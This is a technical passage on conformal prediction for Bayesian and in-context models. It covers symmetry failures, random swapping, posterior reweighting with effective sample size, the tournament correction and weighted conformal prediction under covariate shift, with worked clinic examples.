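If the sampler starts from the posterior for the first $n$ patients and runs only briefly after the new one is added, it may stop before the new patient has had as much influence as the others. This shortcut is attractive because restarting the sampler for every candidate takes a lot of computation.

In the smallest possible case, the clinic has blood pressure readings from two patients and predicts a third patient's, with a target coverage of two thirds, so $k = 2$. The centre of the fully computed posterior is the average of the readings, and each reading's score is its distance from that centre. After a complete refit, the prediction set misses the third reading only if that reading is the farthest of the three from their average, which happens one time in three.

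Suppose instead that the sampler starts at the average of the first two readings and moves only a fraction $\lambda$ of the way to the average of all three. The set then contains the third reading when its distance from the average of the first two is at most $r$ times half the gap between them, where $r = 3/(3-2\lambda)$. For normally distributed readings, this happens with probability $\frac{2}{\pi}\arctan(r/\sqrt{3})$.

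| Share of the distance covered | Coverage, starting from the average of the first two readings | Coverage, starting from a fixed value of 120 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | 67% |
| 50% | 45% | 67% |
| 90% | 61% | 67% |
| 100% | 67% | 67% |

In the last column, the sampler also stops early, and its centre may be badly wrong. Coverage stays on target because the starting value does not depend on any of the three patients. With hundreds of patients and a simple model, one more patient would barely move the posterior, and a warm start would do little harm. The harm grows with the flexibility of the model, and it was severe in the earlier regression example, where the fit left out the new point.

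The one-step update that Bhattacharyya and colleagues analyse is closely related to the warm start. Like add-one-in reweighting, it is symmetric in the $n$ old points but not in all $n+1$ points.

Sequence models also lose symmetry, because the order of the records affects their predictions. A language model that reads patient records from a prompt attaches a position to each one and usually represents it without using any later text. The new patient typically comes last. If the model relies mainly on the most recent record, each candidate becomes evidence for itself and the sets grow too large. Coverage can instead fall below the target if the model relies mainly on the earliest records, because the candidate then has little effect on the predictions.

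Tuning can also break symmetry even when the fit is exact. Fong and Holmes give the example of the lasso, a regression method with a penalty that shrinks coefficients towards zero. If the statistician selects the penalty on the first $n$ points and then runs full conformal prediction with it, the guarantee no longer applies. Retuning on all $n+1$ points for every candidate would restore it. A Bayesian can instead put a prior on the penalty, so that each refit reweights its possible values. Rescaling the features by the average and spread of the first $n$ patients causes a smaller version of the same problem.

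The grid of candidates can also cause a small asymmetry. For a continuous outcome, the clinic can refit only at finitely many values, and Fong and Holmes acknowledge that this makes coverage approximate. A common shortcut is to round the candidate to the grid before fitting but leave the other outcomes unrounded. Rounding all $n+1$ outcomes to the same fixed grid before fitting would restore symmetry without additional fits. The problem does not arise when there are only two possible outcomes.

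### A neglected theory

Samplers often miss part of the posterior, for instance because they stay near one peak and never reach another. The effect on coverage depends on why the sampler misses one theory rather than another.

Suppose the clinic has two theories about a genetic marker. Under theory A, carriers tend to respond and non-carriers tend not to; theory B is the reverse. Each theory gives the outcome it predicts a probability above one half, and that probability varies continuously from patient to patient. In fact, every patient responds with probability one half, regardless of the marker. The clinic has data on nine past patients and predicts the outcome of a tenth. The sampler keeps only one theory, so patients whose outcome matches that theory's prediction score below 0.5, and all others score above 0.5.

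| Theory that the sampler ignores | Coverage at a target of 80% | Coverage at a target of 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Always B | 80% | 50% |
| The one with fewer correct predictions among all ten patients (B if tied) | 80% | 50% |
| The one with fewer correct predictions among the first nine patients | 75% | 38% |

A sampler that leaves out B behaves like exact inference with a prior of zero on B. The product formula still holds, so the score is symmetric. If B were true, coverage would still be 80%, but the sets would nearly always include the outcome favoured by A, which would usually be wrong.

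The second sampler ignores one theory, and which one it ignores depends on the data. Coverage is unaffected because the tenth patient influences that choice in the same way as each of the others. A chain that restarts on the data from all ten patients and gets stuck on the higher of two peaks would behave roughly like this.

The third sampler resembles a chain that settled on a peak after nine patients and stays there when the tenth arrives. The theory at that peak correctly predicts at least five of the nine past outcomes, and 5.7 (64%) on average, but it predicts the tenth correctly only half the time. The new patient's score therefore tends to rank too high.

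The loss is moderate here because the sampler has only two theories to choose from. If the model contained so many theories that one always fitted all nine past outcomes, and the sampler kept that one, the new outcome would match the kept theory only half the time. Its score would be low enough in eight out of ten of those matching cases, so coverage would be 40% at a target of 80%.

### Swapping the new patient into a random position

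Barber and colleagues showed how to use order-dependent algorithms while keeping the guarantee. The clinic draws a position $K$ uniformly at random from $1,\dots,n+1$, independently of the data. Before fitting, it swaps the new patient with the patient in position $K$. If $K = n+1$, nothing moves. It then runs the algorithm on the reordered sequence, computes all $n+1$ scores from the resulting fit, and uses the same rule as before to decide whether to keep the candidate.

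To see why this works, we can list the scores by position rather than by patient. The data are exchangeable, so the reordered sequence has the same distribution as the original for every value of $K$, and the list of scores is therefore independent of $K$. At most $\alpha(n+1)$ positions in the list are strange, and the new patient is equally likely to occupy any of the $n+1$ positions, so the chance that the new patient's position is strange is at most $\alpha$.

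For exchangeable data, coverage is therefore at least $1-\alpha$, and the algorithm's asymmetry does not lower this bound. If no two scores are tied, coverage is also below $1-\alpha+1/(n+1)$. The result does not require the algorithm to be stable or accurate. The tournament correction of Bhattacharyya and colleagues keeps the approximate updates but applies them to pairs of points. It guarantees only $1-2\alpha$ in general.

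In the marker example, the swap restores the third sampler's coverage to exactly 80%. One time in ten, the new patient stays in the last position, and coverage is 75%. The other nine times, the new patient is among those who determine which theory survives, and coverage averages 80.5%.

The swap can also repair a warm start or a badly tuned penalty, since both procedures act on an ordered list. But it removes the reason for using them, because in $n$ of the $n+1$ possible draws the candidate becomes one of the first $n$ points, and the clinic then has to repeat the initial fit or the tuning for every candidate.

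Shuffling the whole data set would also restore symmetry, but it would destroy any information in the order. A single swap leaves most patients in place. Barber and colleagues expect the swap to have little effect on accuracy for many algorithms, but they warn about models in which the most recent point matters most.

Their simulations suggest that an order-dependent method can widen the intervals only slightly. They compared ordinary full conformal prediction, based on least squares, with a version that combines the swap with a regression and a threshold that both give recent points more weight. On independent data with a target of 90%, the ordinary method covered 90.0% with an average width of 3.31, and the order-dependent version covered 90.7% with a width of 3.42. When the data drifted gradually, the ordinary method covered 83.8% with a width of 3.73, and the order-dependent version covered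 90.7% with a width of 3.45. The gain under drift comes from the weighting and the better regression, which the swap makes permissible.

### In-context networks

The main obstacle to full conformal prediction has been the computation needed to refit the model for each candidate. Some neural networks avoid refitting because they learn from examples in their input (the context) without changing their parameters. Adding a candidate then means adding one row to the context and running the network again.

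Prior-data fitted networks are the most explicitly Bayesian of these, and they apply amortized inference to the prediction itself. Given labelled rows and a query, such a network returns an approximate posterior predictive without listing theories (Park, Park and Chang, 2026, *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*).

Huang, Rossi and colleagues (2025), in *From predictions to confidence intervals*, ran full conformal prediction with a transformer, a network whose layers combine information across all the examples it receives. They give a symmetry argument for leaving out the causal mask, which lets each position draw only on earlier ones. Over 1,000 runs with a 90% target, coverage approached 90% as the context grew. Part of any shortfall at short contexts comes from their selection rule, which rounds $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ down where the standard rule rounds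 up. With 14 labelled examples, their rule keeps a candidate ranked up to 13th out of 15, which guarantees only 86.7% coverage. They note that models that read their context in sequence would need the extension by Barber and colleagues.

Deng and colleagues built the symmetry into the architecture. For each candidate label, their transformer receives the $n+1$ labelled examples as context and the same $n+1$ inputs as queries. Context examples can attend to one another, but each query can attend only to the context and itself, so the predictions do not depend on the order of the context.

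A symmetric network can still produce poor sets. Full conformal prediction scores each example against a context that already contains its label, so a network could look up the matching row and copy the label. All $n+1$ scores would then be equal, and every candidate would stay in the set. Deng and colleagues report that ordinary training often leads to overly large sets. They instead trained their network on many auxiliary tasks with a loss that penalizes large sets and sets that exclude the true label. Penalizing size does not undermine the coverage guarantee, which comes from the attention pattern and holds for any parameter values that training produces.

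They tested the method with 19 labelled examples per task and a coverage target of 90%. In one experiment, the network had to identify which of four symbols a radio transmitter had sent, given a distorted signal; in the other, it had to tell two classes of images apart.

| Task | Possible labels | Average set size | Reduction compared with an ordinarily trained in-context network |
|---|---|---|---|
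| Radio symbols | 4 | 1.216 | 6.99% |
| Images | 2 | 1.091 | 5.73% |

Coverage was around 90% for all methods, as the theorems predict, so the set sizes are more informative. The split versions had to divide the 19 examples into ten for fitting and nine for calibration, and their sets were larger. On the radio task, full conformal prediction took about 2.9 milliseconds per new input, compared with about 60 milliseconds for a method that updated its parameters by gradient descent for each candidate.

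These are small problems with few labels. For a continuous outcome, the network has to run once for every value on a grid, and a long context makes each run slower. *Predictive Inference Is Really Free with In-Context Learning* proposes an alternative that takes less compute, in which the network predicts each labelled example from a context that leaves it out. No candidate values enter the context, but the coverage guarantee requires the network's predictions to be stable.

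Park and colleagues used split conformal prediction with TabPFN and TabICL, two large pre-trained networks for tabular data. They found that moving labelled rows from the context to the calibration set could bring coverage closer to the target, even though it made the point predictions less accurate. Full conformal prediction would avoid that trade-off but would require running the model repeatedly.

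Symmetry matters even in Park and colleagues' split procedure, because the software processes calibration and test rows together in one batch. If a row's prediction depended on its position in the batch, the same fixed function would no longer score every patient. They therefore assume that reordering the query rows only reorders the predictions. They call this assumption natural for these architectures if suitable masking separates the test rows, but they do not prove it for the released software.

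The context rows need a similar check before anyone uses such a model for full conformal prediction. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) examines whether predictions change when a user reorders rows or columns or renames the classes. It reports that simple edits to existing models "restore exact invariance" without reducing accuracy, which suggests that some released models lack at least one of these invariances. Of these, the conformal proof needs only invariance to row order, which a clinic can test by submitting the same augmented table with its rows in several orders and comparing the scores.

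## Reweighting posterior samples instead of refitting

Refitting a Bayesian model for every candidate outcome is slow. In the diabetes experiment of Fong and Holmes, one MCMC run took about 22 seconds, so refitting for 100 candidates would take more than half an hour for a single new patient. They avoid this by running the sampler once, on the past patients alone, and reweighting the posterior samples to approximate each refit.

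### Deriving the weights

Adding a patient to a Bayesian model multiplies the posterior by one more likelihood factor. If $D_n$ is the data on the $n$ past patients and $D^y$ also includes the new patient with candidate outcome $y$, then

$$\pi(\theta \mid D^y) = \frac{\pi(\theta \mid D_n)\, f_\theta(y \mid X_{n+1})}{\int f_t(y \mid X_{n+1})\, \pi(t \mid D_n)\, dt}.$$

The refitted prediction for any patient is therefore a ratio of two averages over the old posterior, as Deliu and Liseo show step by step. With $K$ theories $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_K$ drawn from $\pi(\theta \mid D_n)$, both averages become sums:

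$$\hat p(Y_i \mid X_i, D^y) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k\, f_{\theta_k}(Y_i \mid X_i), \qquad w_k = \frac{f_{\theta_k}(y \mid X_{n+1})}{\sum_{j} f_{\theta_j}(y \mid X_{n+1})}.$$

In this method, called add-one-in reweighting, the candidate outcome determines the weights. Suppose the clinic draws four posterior samples after its first four patients, with response rates of 50%, 50%, 80% and 80%. If the candidate is a non-response, each sample is weighted in proportion to the probability it gives a non-response, which is 0.5, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.2. The predicted probability of a response falls from 0.65 to 0.59, close to the 0.58 that an exact refit would give.

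All $n+1$ scores use the same weights, so the clinic evaluates each patient's likelihood under each sample only once. Each new candidate then requires one matrix multiplication. In the diabetes experiment, this took 0.7 seconds per data split on top of the MCMC run.

### What a finite sample leaves out

With infinitely many exact samples, reweighting reproduces the posterior on $D^y$. This posterior is a product with one factor per patient, so the score is symmetric. But when the sample is finite, the past patients determine which theories it contains, and the new patient can only change the weights of those theories.

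In the clinic's example, the exact posterior gives the 20% theory a probability of 0.037 after four patients. There is a 47% chance that this theory never appears among 20 samples. If the fifth patient doesn't respond, the theory's probability should rise to 0.090, but reweighting leaves it at zero if the theory is missing from the samples.

In the extreme case of a single sample, the weight is 1 for every candidate because the formula divides the likelihood by itself. The candidate is effectively left out of the fit, while the past patients remain in it. This is the "deletion" shortcut from the regression example with 50 coefficients and 100 points, where nominal 90% intervals covered about 59% of new outcomes.

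One posterior sample does slightly better than that, covering about 65% in the same regression with a flat prior and a known noise level. This is because the random draw adds error to the predictions for past patients as well as the new one, which hides part of the overfitting. Infinitely many samples would restore 90% coverage. How quickly coverage approaches that level depends on how far the new patient moves the posterior.

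### The diabetes experiment

Fong and Holmes tested the method on the diabetes data that Wu and colleagues later reused. The task was to predict disease progression in 442 patients from ten measurements each. They split the data 50 times, with 70% for fitting and 30% for testing, and drew 8,000 posterior samples for each split. The target coverage was 80%. Their model was a linear regression with a prior favouring small coefficients, and they ran it with the same two noise priors as Wu and colleagues, one reasonable and one favouring very little noise.

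A further test used a reasonable prior on the noise but a prior on the coefficients that forces them all close to zero. Lengths below are in standard deviations of the outcome.

| Prior | Credible interval: coverage | Length | Conformal interval: coverage | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasonable | 80.6% | 1.84 | 80.8% | 1.87 |
| Very little noise | 56.3% | 1.14 | 80.9% | 1.87 |
| Coefficients near zero | 77.9% | 2.56 | 80.9% | 2.60 |

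The conformal interval has the same length in the first two rows because the bad noise prior hardly affects the ranking of the scores. A length of 1.14 corresponds to a noise standard deviation of about 0.44, whereas about 0.7 would fit the data. But the model uses the same noise level for every patient, so a patient's score depends mainly on the distance between outcome and prediction. The third prior makes the predictions themselves worse. The intervals keep their coverage but are 40% longer than the 1.86 the same model gives with a weak prior on the coefficients.

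Wu and colleagues repeated the first two comparisons. Their version of this conformal method covered 79.2% under both noise priors, even though the credible intervals did worse than in the original experiment. They fitted the model to 52.5% of the patients rather than 70%, which gives a bad prior more influence.

Fong and Holmes also tested a case with less data per parameter. They simulated five groups of ten points each, with different noise levels across groups, and fitted a model that assumes equal noise. To keep coverage within each group, they ranked the new point's score only against scores from its own group. This requires exchangeability only within groups.

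At a target of 80%, the credible intervals covered 52% in the noisiest group and 100% in the quietest. The conformal intervals covered 81% and 84%, with average lengths of 7.27 and 1.23. The standard errors are about two percentage points, too large to detect a small loss of coverage from reweighting.

### Checking the weights

A user can check whether a few samples dominate by computing the effective sample size,

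$$\mathrm{ESS} = \frac{1}{\sum_k w_k^2}.$$

The effective sample size equals $K$ if all weights are equal and 1 if a single sample has all the weight. Fong and Holmes computed it across candidate outcomes in the diabetes experiment, after allowing for correlation between successive MCMC samples, and judged it large enough for reliable scores at 80% coverage. Under the bad noise prior, it fell faster as candidates moved away from the centre. A sufficient effective sample size is harder to achieve with a higher coverage target, because the edges of the set lie at more extreme outcomes.

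The weights should be stable in ordinary models because adding a patient usually narrows the posterior, so the existing samples already cover the region that matters. The weights are also likelihood values, which are typically bounded. Removing a patient, however, requires dividing by a likelihood, which can produce enormous weights when that likelihood is close to zero.

In the appendix to their paper, Fong and Holmes compared add-one-in with a version that also removes each past patient before scoring that patient. For one test patient, the two intervals agreed to within the grid spacing, but the second method took 307 milliseconds instead of 12 and had a slightly lower effective sample size. The second method has an advantage for models that pass exactly through every data point, such as a Gaussian process without noise, because add-one-in then gives all $n+1$ patients the same perfect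 score and the interval becomes the whole real line.

The effective sample size can't show whether the samples came from the right posterior. With one sample, it is 1 out of 1, the highest possible value. In the clinic's example with a non-response as the candidate, it is 79% of the number of draws when they come from the exact posterior, and 86% when they come from the network's less accurate one.

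Fong and Holmes caution that the intervals are approximate because of Monte Carlo error and rely on representative samples to preserve exchangeability. They add that the weights may become unstable if the new point has very high leverage, meaning it would move the posterior a long way.

### Where the uncorrected method fails

Bhattacharyya and colleagues tested what happens as one point's influence grows. They simulated a linear model with 100 data points and between 20 and 100 coefficients, with a target coverage of 90%. They tried add-one-in, deletion, rounding the candidate to a grid, and updating the fitted model by one gradient step. All four worked reasonably well with few coefficients, but their coverage fell far below the target as the number of coefficients approached the number of data points.

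The choice of prior explains much of add-one-in's failure. The prior centres every coefficient at 10 with a standard deviation of 1, while the true coefficients are typically 0.7 in size at dimension 20 and 0.3 at dimension 100. At dimension 20, the data largely override the prior, and the prior shifts predictions for new cases by about 0.6, less than the noise. At dimension 100, a rough calculation puts the shift at about 22, while the posterior's standard deviation for such a prediction is only about 3.

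The true outcome is then far from the predictions of all 100 posterior samples. Reweighting gives nearly all the weight to the closest sample, whose prediction is still much too far away. An exact refit would move the posterior further towards the new case, and full conformal prediction would keep its coverage despite the bad prior.

The one-step method also used an unfavourable step size. At dimension 100, a step size of 10 changes the prediction for the new case by about ten times the error the step is supposed to correct. The simulation therefore shows how badly shortcuts without a guarantee can fail, but does not estimate how often well-tuned ones would.

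On real data, the same group found no loss of coverage from add-one-in. They repeated the diabetes experiment with 8,000 samples per fit, and the uncorrected method covered 79.86% against a target of 80%. This result is only weakly reassuring, because one more patient can't move the posterior much when the model is already fitted to about 309 patients with ten measurements each.

### The tournament correction

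The same paper offers a way to keep the cheap weights and still guarantee some coverage. The uncorrected method brings only the new patient into the posterior by reweighting. The corrected one does this for a past patient as well, and compares the two:

1. Remove past patient $i$ and draw samples from the posterior given the other $n-1$.
2. Weight each sample by the likelihood of patient $i$'s outcome times the likelihood of the candidate.
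3. Compute both patients' scores from these weighted samples. The patient with the higher score, who fits worse, wins the game.

The clinic compares the new patient's nonconformity score with each past patient's, and rejects the candidate value if the new patient's score is higher in at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ comparisons. With deletion, both patients in a comparison are left out of the fit, and the procedure is the same as an older method, leave-one-out cross-conformal prediction.

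To see what this guarantees, imagine that the candidate is the true outcome and that all $n+1$ patients play one another. Call a patient strange if they win at least $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$ games, and let $m$ be the number of strange patients. Each game has at most one winner, so at least one strange patient wins no more than half of the $m-1$ games against other strange patients. This patient can also win at most all $n+1-m$ games against the rest. Hence

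$$(1-\alpha)(n+1) \;\le\; \frac{m-1}{2} + (n+1-m),$$

which rearranges to $m \le 2\alpha(n+1) - 1$. The games treat all patients alike, so the new patient is as likely to be strange as anyone else, with probability below $2\alpha$. Coverage is therefore at least $1-2\alpha$.

With 99 past patients and a target of 90%, a patient counts as strange if it wins at least 90 of its 99 comparisons with the others. In full conformal prediction, all scores come from one fit, so they rank the patients in a single order and only ten can have that many wins. In the tournament, each pair has its own fit, and the results can be circular, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Up to 19 patients can then reach 90 wins, if each beats all 81 patients outside the group and nine of the other 18 within it. This lowers the guarantee to about 80%, although such an arrangement is unlikely in practice.

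In the simulations, the corrected methods' coverage stayed close to 90% at every dimension, including those where the uncorrected methods' coverage fell sharply. Each dimension had only 100 trials, so the standard error is about three percentage points. On the diabetes data, add-one-in had 79.86% coverage and an average length of 1.8552 both with and without the correction.

### When the guarantee improves

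Bhattacharyya and colleagues prove a stronger bound if the scores are stable. Write $s(z; D + \{z', z''\})$ for the score of $z$ when the data $D$ enter through the posterior samples and the points in braces enter by reweighting. Stability means that for every past patient $i$,

$$P\Big(\big|s(Z_{n+1}; D_{n\setminus i} + \{Z_i, Z_{n+1}\}) - s(Z_{n+1}; D_n + \{Z_{n+1}\})\big| \le \varepsilon\Big) \ge 1-\nu,$$

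where $D_{n\setminus i}$ is the data without patient $i$. In words, the new patient's score rarely changes by more than $\varepsilon$ when one past patient moves from the fitted data to the reweighted points. The user must also enlarge the set slightly, by counting a win only if the margin exceeds $2\varepsilon$. Coverage is then at least $1-\alpha-3\sqrt{\nu}$.

The proof compares the tournament with an ideal ranking. Each patient's ideal score comes from fitting the model to everyone else and adding that patient by reweighting. These scores are exchangeable, so the usual rank argument applies. The clinic can't compute them, because the fitted data would have to include the new patient's true outcome. But under stability, both scores in a game usually lie within $\varepsilon$ of their ideal values. A win by more than $2\varepsilon$ then implies a higher ideal score, and the term $3\sqrt{\nu}$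 accounts for the exceptions.

This bound requires very few exceptions. If the score changes too much in 1% of cases, the guaranteed coverage falls by 30 percentage points. At a target of 90%, the bound improves on $1-2\alpha$ only if $\nu$ is below about one in 900. The user also needs to know $\varepsilon$ to enlarge the set by the right amount.

A similar bound exists for the uncorrected method, but it requires a stronger kind of stability, in which all the approximate scores, including the new patient's, must be close to those from an exact refit. This is hard to satisfy in flexible models, where a patient's own outcome has a large effect on their prediction. In a simulation with 100 points and 20 coefficients, the tournament's condition held at much smaller values of $\varepsilon$ and $\nu$ for all four shortcuts.

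### The cost of leaving each patient out

The correction requires about $n$ times as much computation, because it needs a separate posterior for each past patient, fitted without that patient. With 309 patients and 22 seconds per MCMC run, sampling would take nearly two hours. The clinic can reuse these samples for every candidate and every new patient, since no fit includes the new patient.

For Bayesian models, the paper also describes a shortcut based on rejection sampling. The clinic draws theories from the posterior on all $n$ patients. To remove patient $i$, it keeps each theory with probability $c_i / f_\theta(Y_i \mid X_i)$, where $c_i$ is a positive lower bound on that likelihood over all theories. Theories that fit patient $i$ well are discarded more often, which cancels that patient's influence.

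In the clinic's example, the lowest probability of a response under any theory is 0.2. Removing a responder therefore means keeping every draw of the 20% theory, 40% of the draws of the 50% theory and 25% of the draws of the 80% theory. Ordinary linear regression has no such lower bound, because coefficients far enough from the truth make any outcome arbitrarily improbable.

### Samples from a biased network

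So far, the samples have come at least approximately from the correct posterior for the chosen model. An amortized network may instead sample from the wrong distribution, however many samples it draws.

Uncorrected reweighting is then symmetric only for a narrow class of errors. Suppose the network's posterior equals the exact one times an error factor $e(\theta, D_n)$, up to rescaling. After adding the candidate, the reweighted posterior is proportional to

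$$e(\theta, D_n)\; \pi(\theta) \prod_{i=1}^{n+1} f_\theta(Y_i \mid X_i),$$

with $Y_{n+1}$ standing for the candidate. The product treats all patients alike, but the error factor depends on the first $n$ and not on the new one. For the whole expression to be symmetric, the error factor must be the same function of $\theta$ for every data set, apart from rescaling. In other words, the network has to compute the exact posterior for some fixed prior, even if it is the wrong prior.

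The earlier example with two blood pressure readings shows which errors matter. The clinic predicts a third reading with a target coverage of two thirds. With a flat prior and a known noise level, the exact posterior for the centre is a Gaussian around the average of the two readings. Suppose the network's posterior has the right mean but the wrong variance, and the clinic reweights infinitely many samples from it.

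| Network's posterior variance, relative to the exact one | Coverage at a target of 67% |
|---|---|
| One quarter | 41% |
| One half | 49% |
| Correct | 67% |
| One and a half times | 85% |
| Double | 100% |

An overconfident network gives the candidate too little influence on the fit, so the new reading looks more unusual than it should. An underconfident network gives the candidate too much influence, and at double the variance the prediction set contains every possible value. But if the network has the right variance and always puts the centre 5 units too high, coverage is exactly 67%. A constant shift has the same effect as a prior that favours higher values, so it leaves the scores symmetric.

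An error in the variance matters much less when there are many data points and few parameters. But in the regression with 50 coefficients and 100 points, coverage falls from 90% to about 70% if the network halves all posterior standard deviations.

For samples from variational inference, Fong and Holmes suggest correcting the weights for the approximation, though they leave this for future work. The correction multiplies each sample's weight by the ratio of the exact posterior to the approximate one. For the network in the clinic's example, these ratios are 0.37, 0.61 and 1.99 for the three theories, and applying them recovers the exact posterior in the limit of many samples.

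The remedy works only if the user can compute the approximation's density, not just draw samples from it, and if the approximation gives some probability to every theory the exact posterior allows. It also needs a likelihood the user can compute, as plain add-one-in does, so neither method works for many of the simulators to which researchers apply amortized inference.

The tournament's $1-2\alpha$ guarantee holds however biased the network is, because its proof does not require the samples to come from the correct posterior. The proof does require the scoring rule to treat the $n-1$ fitted patients alike and the two reweighted patients alike. The sampler's random seeds must also be chosen in a way that treats all pairs alike, for instance independently for every run. Under these conditions, coverage at a 90% target is at least 80%.

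The clinic must query the network again for each past patient, leaving that patient out. The rejection shortcut isn't safe because dividing by a patient's likelihood removes that patient's influence only if the posterior is exact. A biased network may have used the patient's outcome in some other way, and some of that influence would remain in the samples.

Fong and Holmes used MCMC, and Bhattacharyya and colleagues used MCMC for the diabetes data and exact draws for the simulations, so neither group tested a biased sampler. Wu and colleagues came closer in an image classification experiment with 200 classes. They approximated the posterior with 30 samples from Monte Carlo dropout, which produces varied predictions by randomly switching off parts of a network. The conformal Bayesian method covered 79.3% against a target of 80%, and its sets contained about 123 classes on average. But Wu and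 colleagues were checking whether the methods scale, and they did not vary the bias of the samples.

An amortized network also makes reweighting less necessary, because a refit takes only one forward pass. If the network is symmetric, the full $1-\alpha$ guarantee requires 100 passes per new patient for 100 candidates. The tournament would need 309 passes for the diabetes data and could reuse the results for all future patients, but its guarantee is weaker.

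## Weighted conformal prediction depends on the weights

Every guarantee so far assumes that the new patient is exchangeable with the calibration patients. Weighted conformal prediction relaxes this assumption by reweighting the calibration patients, rather than the posterior samples, to match a deployment distribution $Q$ that differs from the calibration distribution $P$. Wrong weights can reduce coverage, although a poor posterior in the score still does not.

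### The weighted threshold

*Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift* (Tibshirani, Foygel Barber and colleagues, 2019) developed the method for cases where the distribution of the features changes but the distribution of the outcome given the features does not. If the clinic's share of elderly patients rises from 20% to 50%, for example, an elderly patient must still be as likely to respond as before. The weight of a patient with features $x$ is $w(x) = \frac{dQ_X}{dP_X}(x)$, which is again 2.5 for an elderly patient and 0.625 for a younger one in this example.

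For a new patient with features $x$, the clinic divides each weight by the total, which includes the new patient's own weight:

$$p_i(x) = \frac{w(X_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)}, \qquad p_\infty(x) = \frac{w(x)}{\sum_{j=1}^n w(X_j) + w(x)}.$$

Each calibration score $S_i$ has mass $p_i(x)$. The new patient's score is unknown, so the method places its mass at infinity. The threshold is the smallest value at which the accumulated mass reaches $1-\alpha$. If all weights are equal, every patient has mass $1/(n+1)$ and the threshold is the same as in ordinary conformal prediction.

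Unlike in ordinary split conformal prediction, the threshold depends on who the new patient is. Suppose the clinic has ten calibration patients, two elderly and eight younger, whose weights sum to 10. If the new patient is elderly, the total is 12.5, and the new patient's own mass, which is placed at infinity, is 20%. At a target of 80%, the threshold is the largest calibration score. At 90%, it is infinite and the set contains every outcome. If the new patient is younger, the mass at infinity is only 5.9%, so the threshold is finite at both targets.

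The clinic needs to know the ratio only up to a constant factor, because a constant that multiplies all the weights cancels.

### Why the right weights give coverage

Suppose we see all $n+1$ patients, including their outcomes, but don't know which one is new. If $p$ and $q$ are the densities under $P$ and $Q$, the arrangement in which patient $i$ is the new one has density

$$q(z_i)\prod_{j \ne i} p(z_j) = w(x_i) \prod_{j=1}^{n+1} p(z_j).$$

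This equality requires the outcome to depend on the features in the same way under $P$ and $Q$, since otherwise the ratio $q(z_i)/p(z_i)$ would also involve the outcome. The product on the right is the same for every $i$, so the probability that patient $i$ is the new one is $w(x_i)$ divided by the sum of all $n+1$ weights.

The new score is thus a random draw from the list of scores, with the masses defined above. By the definition of a quantile, it is at most the weighted $(1-\alpha)$ quantile of that list with probability at least $1-\alpha$.

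The clinic can't compute this quantile, because the list contains the unknown score. Replacing that score with infinity doesn't affect whether the set contains the outcome, because the quantile stays the same if the score was above it and can't fall if the score was at or below it. The set therefore covers the true outcome with probability at least $1-\alpha$ under $Q$, for any fixed score function and, in full conformal prediction, for any symmetric one.

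With weights, coverage may exceed the target by more than in the unweighted case, because a single calibration patient may carry a large share of the total weight. Without weights, the excess is below $1/(n+1)$ if no scores are tied. Lei and Candès (2020) prove in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* that the excess in the weighted case shrinks as the calibration set grows, if the weights have a bounded moment of order above one.

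### Where the weights come from

In a few cases, the user knows the weights from the study design. Lei and Candès want to predict how a patient drawn from the whole population would respond to treatment. They have outcomes under treatment only for the treated patients, whose features may differ from the whole population's. The correct weight is proportional to one over the probability of treatment, which the designers of a randomized trial set. With perfect compliance, the prediction sets have guaranteed coverage even if the base model is completely wrong.

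Outside such trials, someone has to estimate the weights. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish calibration patients from deployment patients by their features. If the classifier gives a patient with features $x$ a probability $h(x)$ of coming from deployment, the odds $h(x)/(1-h(x))$ estimate the weight up to a constant. This requires no outcomes from deployment patients.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested this approach on 1,503 measurements of the noise made by aircraft wing sections. In each of 5,000 random splits, they fitted a linear regression on one quarter of the data and calibrated it on another. They then resampled the remaining half with weights they had chosen, so that some conditions became more common. The target coverage was 90%.

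| Method | Deployment data | Average coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary split conformal | Not shifted | 90.2% |
| Ordinary split conformal | Shifted | 82.2% |
| Weighted, true weights | Shifted | 90.8% |
| Weighted, estimated by logistic regression | Shifted | 91.0% |
| Weighted, estimated by random forest | Shifted | 91.0% |

Estimating the weights did not reduce coverage here, but there were only five features, and logistic regression had exactly the right form for the shift. The random forest, which did not have that advantage, sometimes estimated a probability of exactly 1 that a measurement came from the shifted data. This makes the weight infinite, so the experimenters limited the forest's probabilities to between 0.01 and 0.99. Some of its intervals were still much longer than those from logistic regression.

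Density ratios are harder to estimate with many features, but sometimes the shift acts through only one of them. If the clinic's deployment population has more elderly patients but is unchanged within each age group, the weight depends on age alone. Tibshirani and colleagues describe a hospital that shares only the proportion of its patients who have some sensitive trait. Under a similar assumption, that proportion would be enough to compute the weights.

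### The distribution that the weights imply

Suppose the clinic uses estimated weights $\hat w$. These are the correct weights for some deployment distribution, namely

$$d\hat Q_X = \frac{\hat w}{E_P[\hat w(X)]}\, dP_X .$$

The coverage proof therefore applies unchanged to $\hat Q$, provided the clinic fitted $\hat w$ on data independent of the calibration set. It guarantees coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ under $\hat Q$, but the clinic's patients come from $Q$.

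For any given calibration set, "the prediction set contains the outcome" is an event that depends only on the new patient. The probabilities that $Q$ and $\hat Q$ give to this event differ by at most the total variation distance between them. Averaging over calibration sets gives

$$P_Q\big(Y_{n+1} \in C(X_{n+1})\big) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Q,\hat Q).$$

The outcome depends on the features in the same way under both distributions, so only the features contribute to this distance. It equals half the integral of the absolute difference between the two feature densities. If we write both as weights times $P$, and rescale the weights to average 1 under $P$, we get

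$$d_{\mathrm{TV}}(Q,\hat Q) = \tfrac12\, E_P\big|\hat w(X) - w(X)\big| .$$

Lei and Candès prove the bound in this form, with the factor ½ and rescaled weights. *Calibrated for Which Policy?* (Mittal and Gupta, 2026) omits the ½ because it does not rescale the estimated weights.

### A worked example

Suppose the patients fall into two regions of feature space, A and B. $P$ puts 0.9 on A and 0.1 on B, while $Q$ puts 0.5 on each. The true weights are 0.56 on A and 5 on B. An estimate of $Q$ that puts 0.2 on B implies weights of 0.89 on A and 2 on B. The mean absolute error under $P$ is $0.9 \times 0.33 + 0.1 \times 3 = 0.6$, so the bound allows coverage to fall by up to 30 percentage points.

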